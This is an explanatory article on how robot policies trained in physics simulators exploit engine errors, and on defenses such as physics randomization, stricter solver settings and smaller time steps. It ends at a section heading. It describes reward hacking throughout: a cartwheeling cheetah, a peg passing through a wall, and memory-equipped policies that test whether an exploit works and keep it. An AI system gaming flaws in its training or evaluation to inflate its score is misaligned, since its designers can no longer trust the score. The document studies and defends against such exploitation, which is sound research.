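# Physics randomization and stricter solver settings as defenses against simulator exploitation

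## How trained policies come to depend on simulator errors

A physics engine is a program that computes how simulated bodies move, touch and slide. Robotics researchers use physics engines to train policies, the programs (usually neural networks) that turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts in the simulated world, a formula scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise that score, called the reward. Training on the physical robot is rarely practical. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a stable walking gait takes tens of millions of interactions to learn, which would mean months of continuous operation on hardware.

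Every physics engine simulates some physics incorrectly. A policy can earn its reward by relying on such an error, and it then tends to fail in another engine or on a real robot. Engineers can change the engine itself to prevent this exploitation, but they disagree about how.

### One update of a physics engine

A physics engine advances the simulated world in small time steps. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports steps of 2 to 4 milliseconds in the robot-manipulation benchmarks it audits. The policy's control interval, the time between two decisions, spans tens of time steps in those benchmarks.

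Within one step the engine has three jobs. Collision detection goes through the pairs of shapes and reports, for each pair that touches or nearly touches, where the contact lies, which way the surfaces face and how far apart they are. The distance is negative if the shapes overlap. Next, the constraint solver looks for the contact and joint forces that stop bodies from passing through each other and that respect friction. In the notation of Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, slightly simplified, those forces f must satisfy

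M·a + b = u + Jᵀf

where M holds the masses and inertias, a is the acceleration, b collects gravity and the forces that come from the motion itself, u is the motor torques, and Jᵀ translates forces at the contact points into forces on the joints. Finding f is the hard part, because pushing at one contact changes what happens at the others. Solvers usually get there by repeated approximation and stop when the answer is good enough or the allotted rounds run out.

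Last, the engine moves everything forward by one time step Δt. Most simulators update the velocity v first and then use the new velocity to update the position x:

v′ = v + a·Δt
x′ = x + v′·Δt

The step function of MuJoCo, a physics engine that many reinforcement-learning researchers use to test their algorithms, first computes the current accelerations and then integrates them over the time step.

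### Parameter, numerical and model error

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, attribute the gap between simulation and reality to inaccurate parameters, the discretized integration in typical solvers, and physical phenomena the simulator omits. These are parameter, numerical and model errors, respectively.

A parameter error is a wrong value for a quantity that the model includes. For example, if a simulated suitcase weighs 8 kilograms but the real one weighs 20 when packed, the simulated one slides too easily. Correcting the mass fixes the error.

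Numerical error is the difference between what the engine computes and the exact solution of its own equations. For example, if a cup slips from a hand and falls for a time T, the exact distance is ½gT², where g is the acceleration of gravity. The two update rules above give ½gT² + ½gTΔt, so the error is proportional to the time step Δt. With a step of 4 milliseconds, a cup that should fall 1.23 metres in half a second falls about 1 centimetre too far.

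Model error is the error that remains when every parameter is correct and the numerical solution is exact. For example, researchers often train walking robots on rigid, flat floors because deformable ground takes so much computation to simulate, and Bao and colleagues note that the resulting policies fail on carpet and grass. Changing the friction value or shrinking the time step will not make a rigid floor sink underfoot. Contact rules contain subtler model errors. Many engines replace the exact friction problem with an easier one, and Beker and colleagues show that this can introduce lift-off, in which a sliding body rises slightly from the surface. Solving the easier problem more precisely does not remove the lift-off.

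An artifact is simulated behavior that results from a simulator error and has no counterpart in real physics. One artifact can combine all three kinds of error. In an episode that Zhou and colleagues replayed, a policy placed a can inside a basket and let go, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single time step. PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine, had reported an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall. Over 99 such events the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres, but in the 35 that the researchers traced, the pieces reported as overlapping were a median 15 millimetres apart. This was a numerical error, caused by a fixed threshold in the distance computation that failed on the tiny triangles making up a thin wall. PhysX then removed the whole false overlap within one step, and 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds is about 5.4 metres per second.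 That response comes from the engine's contact model. MuJoCo, which removes overlaps gradually, threw the can from 5% of 300 test poses at its default setting, against 91% for PhysX. Parameters also had a small effect. When the researchers made the can ten times heavier, PhysX still threw it from 90% of the poses, but more slowly.

### Why training finds errors that testers miss

An engineer checks a simulator by dropping some boxes, driving the robot around and comparing the result with a recording. Training exposes the simulator to far more situations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites speedups of 100 to 1,000 times from running physics and learning on a single GPU, enough to train walking policies for four-legged robots in minutes.

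Random motion might hit on a simulator error once and never return to it, even over many trials, but reinforcement learning repeats actions that increase the reward. If an odd foot angle happens to give the robot an unrealistic push forward, the algorithm makes that angle more likely, later trials vary it, and the push grows. The reward formula doesn't penalize this, because it contains only the terms its designer chose, such as forward speed or the depth of a peg in a hole. Designers seldom add a term for whether the motion is physically possible, because they rely on the physics engine for that. Muratore and colleagues credit Koos and colleagues (2010) with a stronger hypothesis, that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly.

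*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measures this process in another type of simulator, a neural network that predicts motion from recorded data. It describes rebuilt simulators of the four-legged robot ANYmal D that were accurate on held-out recordings but useless for training policies. None of the 10,000 recorded rows was a fall. Policies trained inside the simulators fell there in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but outside them the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Training had pushed the policies into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the data than those of the policy from the original work. A physics engine's errors should be less severe, because it has equations where a learned simulator has only data. But testing a physics engine has the same weakness, because testers sample the motions they have in mind and the optimizer is not limited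 to those.

Simulator exploitation is a form of what AI safety researchers call reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking often comes from a flaw in the reward formula, but in simulator exploitation the formula may be sensible and the flaw is in the simulator.

### A cartwheeling cheetah and a peg inside a wall

HalfCheetah is a standard MuJoCo task in which a simulated runner earns reward for forward speed. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used automated search to choose the training settings. The resulting agents reached about ten times the return of a baseline tuned by human experts. Some cartwheeled instead of running, and some went so fast that they caused a numerical overflow in the simulation. *The importance of hyperparameter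 optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a plain-language account of the work, reproduces MuJoCo's warning that the simulation had become unstable.

One variant of the search returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped sharply. It reliably produced fast runners but tended to suppress the cartwheel, because a cheetah has to fall over before it can learn to roll. Agents could find this high-reward gait only after a stretch of failures, during which a person trying out the simulator would probably have given up.

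In *Midas*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated gripper to push a cylinder into a container with 5 millimetres of clearance all round. The reward encouraged downward motion and added a bonus, larger for faster insertions, once the cylinder reached the target depth, but it had no penalty for passing through the wall. They trained one policy in Bullet, a widely used open-source engine, and another in their own engine, also called Midas, whose contact method prevents overlap. They then tested each policy 200 times. The cylinder's final position overlapped the container in 95% of the Bullet policy's successful tests and in none of the Midas policy's.

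A policy is artifact-dependent if its reward falls sharply once the artifact is gone, and neither case fully establishes this. The overflow proves that MuJoCo broke down, but not how much of the cheetah's speed a more accurate engine would have allowed, since cartwheeling itself is physically possible. The peg evidence is stronger because the recorded successes ended in places that no solid cylinder could occupy. But Chen and colleagues did not run the Bullet policy inside Midas. Even in Midas the inserted cylinders tended to finish close to the wall, so the Bullet policy might have slid the cylinder down the wall and into the hole anyway, or it might have jammed. Only running the unchanged policy in Midas could settle this. Chen and colleagues were also promoting their own simulator, and they used no physical robot.

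### A meaningless score and a failed robot

Simulator errors can make a score stop measuring the skill it is meant to measure, and they can make a policy fail on a physical robot. Either can happen without the other. HalfCheetah exists only in simulation, but a ranking of algorithms by their HalfCheetah returns is still misleading if the top entries come from a numerical breakdown. Lambert and colleagues make a similar complaint, writing that reliance on MuJoCo scores left progress in the field open to gaming.

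Zhou and colleagues measured how far simulator errors can shift a policy's score. They audited LingBot-VA, a model that predicts video together with robot actions, on five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. Its reported success rate was 83.1%. Contact artifacts appeared in 40 of its 44 failures and in 19 of its successes, including some in which the engine may have thrown the can out of the basket and it landed back in. The rate is 75.8% if every affected episode counts as a failure and 98.5% if every one counts as a success, so the published rate was not a reliable measure of the policy's skill. The policy had not exploited the artifacts, which on balance lowered its score, and the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. On the can task, lowering a threshold in the engine raised LingBot-VA's successes from 89 to 98 in 100 new episodes,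 with no change to the policy.

*SPARR* (2026) uses ten assembly tasks on which policies are near-perfect in simulation, and reports that simulation-trained policies usually succeed up to about 80% of the time in the real world. This gap can't be attributed to simulator exploitation alone. Bao and colleagues list robot dynamics, contact modelling, state estimation and numerical solvers as its main sources, and a success rate on hardware combines their effects. A policy may miss the hole because it relied on a simulator artifact or because the camera was a millimetre off.

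Most of the literature measures only failure on the robot, which is understandable because the goal is working robots. Muratore and colleagues consider exploitation interesting in simulation-only studies but highly undesirable in work aimed at hardware. As a result, much of the evidence on defenses shows whether policies transfer better, and much less shows whether they have stopped relying on simulator errors.

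### The defenses under comparison

Designers can change the reward instead of the physics engine. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained policies on a peg-insertion task and measured how deeply the simulated parts overlapped in each episode. They discarded episodes with more than 1 millimetre of overlap and gave the rest less weight the deeper the overlap. The resulting policies succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6% of simulated trials, whether the researchers counted every success or only those with less than half a millimetre of overlap. Policies trained without the check succeeded in less than 40% of trials on both the strictest and the most lenient count, so the unreliable episodes seem to have hampered learning as well as realism. To use this method, designers must know in advance which error to measure.

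Physics randomization trains one policy across many simulations with randomly varied friction, masses, stiffness and other parameters, so a trick that works in only a few of them earns little reward. Stricter solver settings and smaller time steps make the engine solve its equations more accurately, which leaves fewer numerical errors to exploit. Another view is that engineers should first set the simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system, which is called system identification, and then randomize little. Bao and colleagues describe careful calibration followed by narrower randomization as a dominant strategy for walking robots. Tang and colleagues went further and did not randomize the dynamics at all, saying they already knew their robot's dynamics well.

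## The case for randomizing the physics

The argument for randomization is based on the assumption that the simulator will be wrong. Jakobi (1997) made this argument in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, two decades before the method became popular. He bred small neural networks to control robots, scoring each network, keeping the better ones and mutating their offspring over many generations. A single run took hundreds of thousands of trials, far too many for a physical robot. He also knew that any simulation he wrote would leave some things out and get the rest slightly wrong, so he worked out the conditions a controller must meet to succeed on the robot despite those errors.

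Jakobi divided a simulation into two parts. The base set is the interactions between robot and world that the designer chooses to model with care, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. He called everything else implementation aspects, meaning values and processes that the program needs in order to run but that have no basis in reality. Suppose a designer knows that a sensor returns something between 0 and 13 when it points at a certain wall, but not how the readings spread within that range. The program has to return some number, and perhaps it always returns 7. That 7 is an implementation aspect, and a controller that depends on it will probably fail on the real robot.

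Jakobi's remedy was to vary the implementation aspects at random from one trial to the next, so widely that no controller could score well consistently by using them. He also varied the base set, but only by about the error the designer suspects in the model, so that controllers learn to tolerate small errors in the things they are supposed to use. If a controller still scores well in every trial of such a simulation, he argued, "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" the simulation is.

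A poor simulation needs a great deal of variation, and then the most likely outcome is that no reliable controller evolves at all. For a designer, this is much better than evolving a controller that depends on a simulation error and looks successful until it runs on the robot. Enough randomization makes such a controller fail in simulation.

### A controller that needed the noise

Jakobi insisted that the variation come between trials because of an experiment from two years earlier, which he, Husbands and Harvey reported in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, with eight infrared sensors that can also measure ambient light. They built a simulation from measurements of the real motors and sensors and evolved networks for two tasks. One was to keep moving around a 50-centimetre square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard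 cylinders, and the other was to drive towards a desk lamp from the opposite end of a longer arena.

For each task they set the random noise in the simulation to zero, to the level they had observed on the robot, or to double that level. They ran the evolution five times per setting, thirty runs in all, with 1,000 evaluations in each run. Then they loaded the evolved controllers onto the real Khepera and gave each one two marks out of ten. One mark was for the quality of its behavior in simulation, and the other was for how closely the real robot's behavior matched it. The averages were:

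| Noise in the simulation | Obstacles: behavior | Obstacles: match with real robot | Light: behavior | Light: match with real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As observed | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise scored best in every column, but the evidence is thin. The researchers scored their own controllers by eye, and with five runs per setting, the individual scores overlap. For example, one obstacle avoider from the zero-noise runs scored 8 for its match with the real robot, while two from the realistic-noise runs scored 7.

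In the simulation without noise, the robot responded identically every time it met the same situation. One network relied on this to turn exactly ninety degrees each time, which let the robot circle the arena indefinitely and score well. The real Khepera never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit, and it ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

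The other controller, a light-seeker, came from the simulation with doubled noise and depended on that noise rather than merely tolerating it. It used one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors received too little light for the network to register. In simulation, the exaggerated noise kept pushing both readings over the threshold at the same moment, so the robot rolled forward. The real robot had less noise, and it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Jakobi and colleagues gave the controller's behavior in simulation a 7 and its match with reality a 2.

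A controller can rely on noise that is present in every trial, as it can on any other constant feature of the simulation. Jakobi therefore later recommended varying the noise level between trials, along with everything else.

### A maze without a junction

In 1997 he tested the full method on the Khepera with a task that requires memory. The robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and at a T-junction must turn towards the side where the light was. His simulation, about 300 lines of code and two small look-up tables, modelled only a straight corridor. To simulate the junction, the program waited until the robot had travelled a set distance, then rotated it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of another straight corridor, facing the wall. A real junction looks the same from there except behind the robot, where the maze has an opening and the simulation had a solid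 wall.

Jakobi therefore treated the sensor readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect. In some trials the sensors returned their maximum value there, in others low values, and in others random ones. For every trial the program also drew a corridor width between 13 and 23 centimetres, a starting direction up to 22.5 degrees off straight, a lit stretch of 2 to 12 centimetres and a first corridor 40 to 60 centimetres long. The program varied the base set too. It added random offsets to the wheel speeds, which made the robot drift along a different curve in each trial, and slightly changed how the infrared sensors responded.

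Evolution took about four hours on a workstation, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then ran one typical network on the real Khepera 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimetres wide. It turned the right way every time, even in the 11-centimetre corridor, which was narrower than any in the simulation. He did not report results for a network evolved with the false wall left in place. The 60 successes therefore show that a controller from a very rough simulation can transfer to a real robot, but not how much the randomization contributed.

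In his other test, a robot had to use vision to steer towards a white triangle and away from a white square. He used the gantry robot at the University of Sussex, which carries a camera around an arena as if it were a small wheeled robot. Networks evolved directly on the physical machine managed this about 80% of the time under favourable lighting but failed completely when researchers switched on flashing lamps. Jakobi modelled almost nothing about the lamps. In his simulation, a pixel aimed at a white shape returned a value between 14 and 15, one aimed at a black wall returned a value between 0 and 13, and one aimed at the floor or ceiling could return anything. In some trials the values flickered over time, in others they changed only when the robot turned, and in others they stayed fixed. A network that depended on the flicker would have failed in the trials without it, so this variation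 dealt with the problem of the doubled noise.

Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers were extremely robust on the real machine with the lamps flashing. But his first attempts used the network design from the earlier work, and repeated runs never produced a reliable controller, so he had to switch to another design. His argument predicts this kind of visible failure.

### One draw per episode

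Robotics researchers now mostly randomize the simulator's physical parameters directly, which Muratore and colleagues, in their review, single out as the main difference from the early work. Training runs as follows:

1. The designer picks the parameters to vary and a probability distribution for them, p(ξ). The symbol ξ stands for one complete set of values, such as a friction coefficient, a mass and a motor delay.
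2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a ξ and sets up a simulated world with those values.
3. The policy runs in that world until the episode ends, and the program adds up the reward. In the basic version the policy receives its usual sensor readings but not the values in ξ.
4. After a batch of episodes, each with its own draw, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights θ to raise the average return.

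Written as a formula, training maximizes

J(θ) = E_ξ∼p(ξ) [ J(θ, ξ) ]

where J(θ, ξ) is the return that the policy can expect in world ξ, and E is the average over draws. Ordinary training maximizes J(θ, ξ₀) for a single world ξ₀, the designer's best guess.

The review notes that drawing parameters once per episode has no rigorous theoretical justification, but there are practical reasons for it. If the cubes in a stack changed size at every time step while their positions stayed the same, they would separate or overlap, and the engine would respond with motion that nothing in the scene had caused. The randomization would then create artifacts of its own. The noisy light-seeker suggests another reason. If friction jumped at every time step, each episode would contain much the same mixture of frictions, and a policy could adapt to that mixture instead of learning to handle a floor that is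 slippery from start to finish.

Deciding what to vary takes some knowledge of the task. The mass of an idealized rolling ball does not affect its motion, whereas the length of a pendulum is critical to balancing it. The review recommends identifying the few parameters that matter and starting with those.

At the other extreme, OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* describes an experiment that randomized 95 properties at once, including the mass of each link of a robot arm, the friction and damping of a hockey puck that the arm had to push across a table, the height of the table, the noise in the observations and the latency between actions. Varying this latency changes the control interval, not the engine's time step. It prepares a policy for a robot that responds late, but does not address the numerical error in each engine update.

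Although the policies trained only in simulation, they performed about as well on the real arm, pushing the puck to its target from random starting positions. They also tolerated considerable calibration error. Feed-forward networks, which map the current input directly to an action, failed at the task, while long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which carry information forward from earlier readings, succeeded. OpenAI attributes the LSTMs' success to their ability to work out the dynamics from past observations, such as how a particular puck slid after an earlier push. OpenAI later used randomization to train a robot hand to turn a cube.

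These successes in sim-to-real transfer are the main reason the method is popular. They don't show whether, without randomization, the same policies would have exploited the simulator or only been tuned to the wrong friction. Whether randomization prevents exploitation depends on how averaging over different physics settings affects an exploit.

### When an exploit survives the averaging

Suppose a policy can either do the task honestly or use a trick that depends on a simulator error. The trick works in a fraction p of the randomized worlds, where it earns a return of E, and it earns only F in the rest. Honest behavior earns H on average. Since training maximizes the average, the trick loses only if

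p·E + (1 − p)·F < H

which rearranges, as long as E is larger than F, to

p < (H − F) / (E − F)

With E = 30, F = 0 and H = 10, the trick must work in fewer than one third of the worlds. If it works in half of them it averages 15, and the optimizer will prefer it to honest behavior even though it fails every other time. The threshold moves a long way with the numbers:

| Return when the trick works | Return when it fails | Honest return | The trick loses if it works in fewer than |
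|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 33% of worlds |
| 30 | −50 | 10 | 75% of worlds |
| 30 | 9 | 10 | 5% of worlds |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% of worlds |
| 30 | 0 | 2 | 7% of worlds |

Randomization is much more effective when failure carries a large penalty, such as one for falling over. A trick is very hard to remove if attempting it loses almost no reward, or if it earns an enormous reward when it works, like the HalfCheetah cartwheel. The last row describes early training, when the policy has not yet learned the task and earns little without exploiting the simulator. A trick then has to beat only what the policy can do so far, so it may take hold even though a fully trained policy that didn't use it would have scored higher.

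Jakobi's maze was an easy case by this measure. He expected reliable controllers to outscore unreliable ones in the long run, and in the maze he was right. A controller earned points for the distance it travelled plus a bonus of 100 for turning the right way, and his evolved network already scored close to the maximum without exploiting the simulator. An exploit could add almost nothing to that score, so E was about equal to H, the threshold was close to 100%, and nearly any unreliability was enough to make an exploit score worse. Many reinforcement-learning rewards have no such ceiling. A reward for forward speed keeps growing with speed, so an exploit that is fast in only half the worlds can outscore a gait that works steadily in all of them.

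Designers can lower p by widening the ranges, provided that the trick depends on something they randomize. Suppose a foot-sliding trick works only when the friction coefficient is between 0.4 and 0.6. If training draws friction evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, the trick works in half the worlds and survives at the returns in the first row. With a range of 0.2 to 1.0, it works in a quarter of them and loses. Randomizing more parameters can have the same effect. If the trick also needs a light foot, and half of the masses drawn are light enough, it works in only a quarter of the worlds even with the narrower friction range. But in the PhysX tests by Zhou and colleagues, a much heavier can still flew out of the basket, so randomizing its mass would have done little to prevent that artifact. If an error is common to all the draws, p equals 1 and the trick survives whenever its return is higher than that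 of honest behavior.

Wider ranges also make honest behavior harder, which lowers H and with it the threshold. They can introduce new errors too. According to Muratore and colleagues, very low masses quickly produce stiff equations, in which some forces change so fast that the engine may need a different integrator to stay stable. If one draw in fifty makes the simulation unstable, and a policy can turn the instability into a return of 1,000, that trick returns 20 on average. This beats an honest return of 10, even though the trick fails in 98% of draws.

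### Policies that can test for the exploit

So far the policy has had to commit to the trick or to honest behavior without knowing which world it is in. A policy with memory, like the ones that pushed the puck, does not have to. It can try the trick early in the episode, notice whether it worked, and go back to honest behavior if it didn't. If a failed attempt costs c, the policy earns H − c in the worlds where the trick fails. Putting that in place of F gives

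p < c / (E − H + c)

If E = 30, H = 10 and a failed attempt reduces the return by c = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The threshold approaches zero as c does, and at c = 0 the exploit survives however rarely it works. The memory that lets a policy adapt to an unfamiliar robot therefore also lets it keep an exploit for the simulations where it works.

Whether this does any harm depends on the purpose. On a real robot, such a policy would try the exploit, see it fail and carry on with the task. That is fine if the attempt is harmless, but much less acceptable if it involves slamming a gripper into a wall. It is clearly bad for a benchmark score, because the average return still includes whatever the exploit earned in the worlds where it worked.

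### Why a few worlds are not enough

The threshold refers to the fraction of worlds in the whole distribution, but an optimizer works with a finite sample of them. Suppose, with the first set of returns, that the trick works in a quarter of all possible worlds. Its true average return is 7.5, so honest behavior, which returns 10, should win. If the optimizer trains on a single world, there is a one in four chance that the trick works there, in which case the optimizer finds it and gets a return of 30. With ten sampled worlds, the trick comes out ahead if it works in four or more, which has a probability of 22%. With a hundred worlds, the probability that the trick comes out ahead is about 3%.

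The reported scores are too high for the same reason. No policy in this example can truly average more than 10, but the best score in the sample averages 15 with one world, 13.1 with two and about 10.8 with ten.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess the simulation optimization bias. Write Ĵₙ(θ) for the average return of policy θ over n sampled worlds. The bias is

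b = E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ J(θ)

where the first term is the best score in a sample, averaged over possible samples, and the second is the best score over the full distribution. The bias is never negative. For any one policy fixed in advance, the sample average is right on average, and that includes the truly best policy. The optimizer, however, picks its policy after the sample is drawn, so it always finds something that scores at least as well on that sample as the truly best policy does.

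Adding worlds never increases the bias. A policy's average score over n + 1 worlds equals the mean of its average scores over the n + 1 subsets that each leave out one world. Across these subsets, a single policy cannot score higher on average than policies chosen separately for each one. So the expected best score over n + 1 worlds is no higher than over n, while the true optimum stays the same.

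Their example is a catapult that stands on either Mars or Venus. The player chooses how far to stretch the spring without knowing the planet, and wants the shot to go as low as possible. With 30 sampled worlds, the optimism was still about 0.9 metres of height.

### A test for when to stop training

Nobody can compute the bias directly, because it depends on the best possible score over infinitely many worlds. Muratore, Gienger and Peters estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is how much return a policy gives up compared with the best one. Their algorithm, SPOTA, relies on the idea that if a policy improves a lot after more training on fresh worlds, it was fitted too closely to the old ones.

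SPOTA trains a candidate policy on a sample of worlds. It then draws several fresh samples and trains a reference policy on each, starting from a copy of the candidate. The candidate and reference then run in each of the reference's worlds, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and the algorithm records the difference in return. Sometimes the reference does worse, because reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best policy. SPOTA then looks for a better one among the other references and, if there is none, counts the difference as zero. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the average difference. If the bound is below a limit the designer chose, training stops. Otherwise the algorithm starts again with more worlds.

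Muratore and colleagues tested policies on balancing a ball on a tilting plate and a pole on a moving cart. They compared SPOTA with EPOpt, which also randomizes but concentrates on the worlds where the policy does worst, and with plain PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on a single world with the manufacturer's parameter values. In simulation, they changed one parameter at a time and ran each policy 360 times at each value. SPOTA and EPOpt kept their performance across a range of ball masses, friction values and action delays, while PPO's performance dropped. The final bound on the gap was 46 for the ball task. The reward in that task is at most 1 per time step, so a loss of 46 would be about 2% of the maximum over the 2,000 steps of a trial on the real device.

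The researchers ran each policy on the hardware 40 times with the ball and 10 times with the pole, without further training. The randomized policies succeeded in most cases. The PPO policies, which had solved both tasks in simulation, failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. All the methods lost more performance on the pole, which the researchers attribute to effects their equations omitted, such as wear in the cart's plastic gear.

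This is a clean comparison of training with and without randomization on two small systems. It is weaker evidence about the stopping test, because EPOpt had no such test and also transferred. The comparison doesn't establish that the PPO policies were exploiting an error. The researchers guess that the policies failed on the ball because the value for viscous friction was wrong, and a policy can fail for that reason without having exploited the error in simulation.

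The stopping test's guarantee is also conditional, because it bounds the loss only in a new world drawn from the same distribution as the training worlds. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure a real robot belongs to that distribution, and that the test is therefore only as good as the simulator's ability to model the real world.

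## The case for stricter solver settings and smaller steps

Randomization makes an exploit unreliable, whereas stricter solver settings and smaller steps reduce the error that the exploit depends on. In the earlier comparison between a trick and honest behavior, randomization lowers p, the fraction of worlds where the trick works, and a more accurate engine lowers E, the return the trick earns in those worlds. Once E falls below H, the honest return, the trick earns less than honest behavior even if p is 1, so this defense also works against a numerical error that every randomized world shares.

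In 1994, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims gave an early reason to care about simulator accuracy. He used artificial evolution to breed the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures that swam, walked and jumped in a simulated world. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that let energy leak, and even rounding errors. In some runs, creatures reportedly grew paddles and hit themselves to move, because of a bug in how the simulator defined conservation of momentum. A smaller step would not have fixed that bug, since it was in the simulator's rules.

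Sims's simulator adjusted its time step as it ran. The integrator computed an extra estimate of the next state, used it to estimate the error, and changed the step accordingly. It usually took one to five steps per video frame (a thirtieth of a second), or one every 7 to 33 milliseconds. When a step left two bodies overlapping by more than a set tolerance, the simulator shortened that step. Most robotics engines now use a fixed step. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, trace this approach to computer graphics and games, which favored speed over accuracy.

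### Removing the error instead of tolerating it

A policy trained with an accurate engine doesn't have to learn to tolerate false physics, so it avoids the drop in H that comes with wide randomization ranges. A policy with memory also has no reason to test whether an exploit works, because the exploit no longer works in any simulated world.

Accuracy also gives the engineer a definite target, whereas the choice of how widely to randomize friction is a judgement that no calculation confirms. If a contact model is consistent, its simulated motion approaches the exact solution of the engine's equations as the step shrinks. An engineer can keep halving the step until the motion changes too little to matter.

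However, smaller steps reduce numerical error without eliminating it, and an optimizer can exploit small errors by repeating them. Suppose an exploit's return falls in proportion to the step size. If the exploit earns 30 and the intended behavior earns 10, the step must be more than three times smaller before the intended behavior earns more. If the exploit earns 1,000, the step must be more than a hundred times smaller. Defending against modest exploits with greater accuracy therefore takes relatively little computation, but defending against something like a numerical blow-up takes much more, unless the blow-up stops abruptly below a certain step size.

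### Time step and integrator

The time step affects nearly every numerical artifact. The clearest example is tunneling, in which one body passes through another. A point moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 millimetres in a 10-millisecond step. If the engine checks for contact only at the end of each step, the point can jump over a wall 2 millimetres thick. The step has to be under 1 millisecond to guarantee at least one check while the point is inside the wall.

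MuJoCo calls this setting `timestep`. In MJX, the version of MuJoCo that runs on GPUs, the default is 2 milliseconds, according to *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025). Some well-known training tasks use much longer steps. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) lists the settings for several tasks that run on PhysX. The task with the four-legged ANYmal robot has a 5-millisecond step and a 20-millisecond control interval, so the engine takes four steps per decision. The cube-stacking task, which uses a robot arm, has a step and a control interval of one sixtieth of a second, so the engine takes one step per decision.

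An engineer who shortens the simulation step must also raise the number of steps per decision. Otherwise the policy makes decisions more often, which changes the task as well as the simulation's accuracy. The extra steps within each decision interval are called substeps.

Engines also offer a protection against tunneling that takes less computation, continuous collision detection, which checks for collisions along a body's path as well as at its end. In an earlier version of Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot learning toolkit, the PhysX setting for this was `enable_ccd`, which was off by default. The physics engine Rapier can divide a step into smaller pieces for this purpose, but according to its documentation, very small pieces may cause numerical instabilities.

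The integrator is the rule that turns accelerations into new velocities and positions. Halving the step halves the accumulated error with a first-order rule, which most robotics engines use, and cuts it to a quarter with a second-order rule. The error typically appears as a gain or loss of energy, for example when a ball bounces a little too high or too low each time.

Kurtz and Castro tested this by dropping a 0.1-kilogram ball, which in theory loses no energy, from 1 metre and letting it bounce 11 times in 10 seconds. The energy error shrank in proportion to the step size with their first-order method and to the square of the step size with their second-order method. But when they dropped 20 stiff spheres and cubes into a bin, the second-order method was 5 to 20 times slower because it was less stable during contact and had to take much smaller steps. They chose the first-order method for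 the rest of their experiments.

### Iteration count and tolerance

The iteration count limits how many rounds the constraint solver runs to compute the contact forces. Many solvers use some form of the Gauss–Seidel method, which goes through the contacts one at a time and corrects each force while holding the others fixed. One round is too few for two equal boxes stacked on the floor. Before the solver starts, gravity has given both boxes the same small downward speed, s. The solver first corrects the floor contact, which stops the lower box. Then it corrects the contact between the boxes, which makes both move down at s/2, so the lower box sinks into the floor again. After the second round both are sinking at s/4, and each further round halves the speed.

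Too few solver iterations make stacks sink or jitter and let objects slip out of a grip. In a step of one sixtieth of a second, gravity adds about 16 centimetres per second to a box's downward speed. In a stack of boxes, one iteration leaves the boxes sinking at 8 centimetres per second, four iterations at 1 centimetre per second, and eight at 0.6 millimetres per second. Taller stacks need more iterations. Engines often start from the previous step's forces, which helps when little has changed but not at the moment of an impact.

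According to Isaac Lab's *PhysX Backend*, PhysX uses the Temporal Gauss–Seidel solver by default. Each simulated object has separate counts for position and velocity iterations, according to Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison*. The solver takes the largest count requested by any object and clamps it to the range set for the whole scene. Raising the count on a gripper may therefore have no effect if the scene's maximum is lower. In Orbit, the predecessor of Isaac Lab, the default minimum was one position iteration. An example for contact-rich manipulation in Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* uses 8 to 64 position iterations and 1 to 4 velocity iterations.

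A solver's tolerance sets how close its answer must come to satisfying the equations before it stops. PhysX has no global tolerance, so users can set the number of iterations but not the accuracy. In engines with both settings, such as MuJoCo with `iterations` and `tolerance`, a stricter tolerance has no effect if the solver runs out of iterations first.

Tolerance and time step also limit each other, since solving a step very precisely is wasted effort if the step is too long. Kurtz and Castro use a solver tolerance of 10⁻⁸ with a fixed step, because looser values can make contacts unstable. When their method controls the overall error, they loosen the tolerance to a thousandth of the accuracy the user requested. On the bin of spheres and cubes, this saved about 8% of the computing time at an accuracy of 10⁻³.

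### Contact stiffness and regularization

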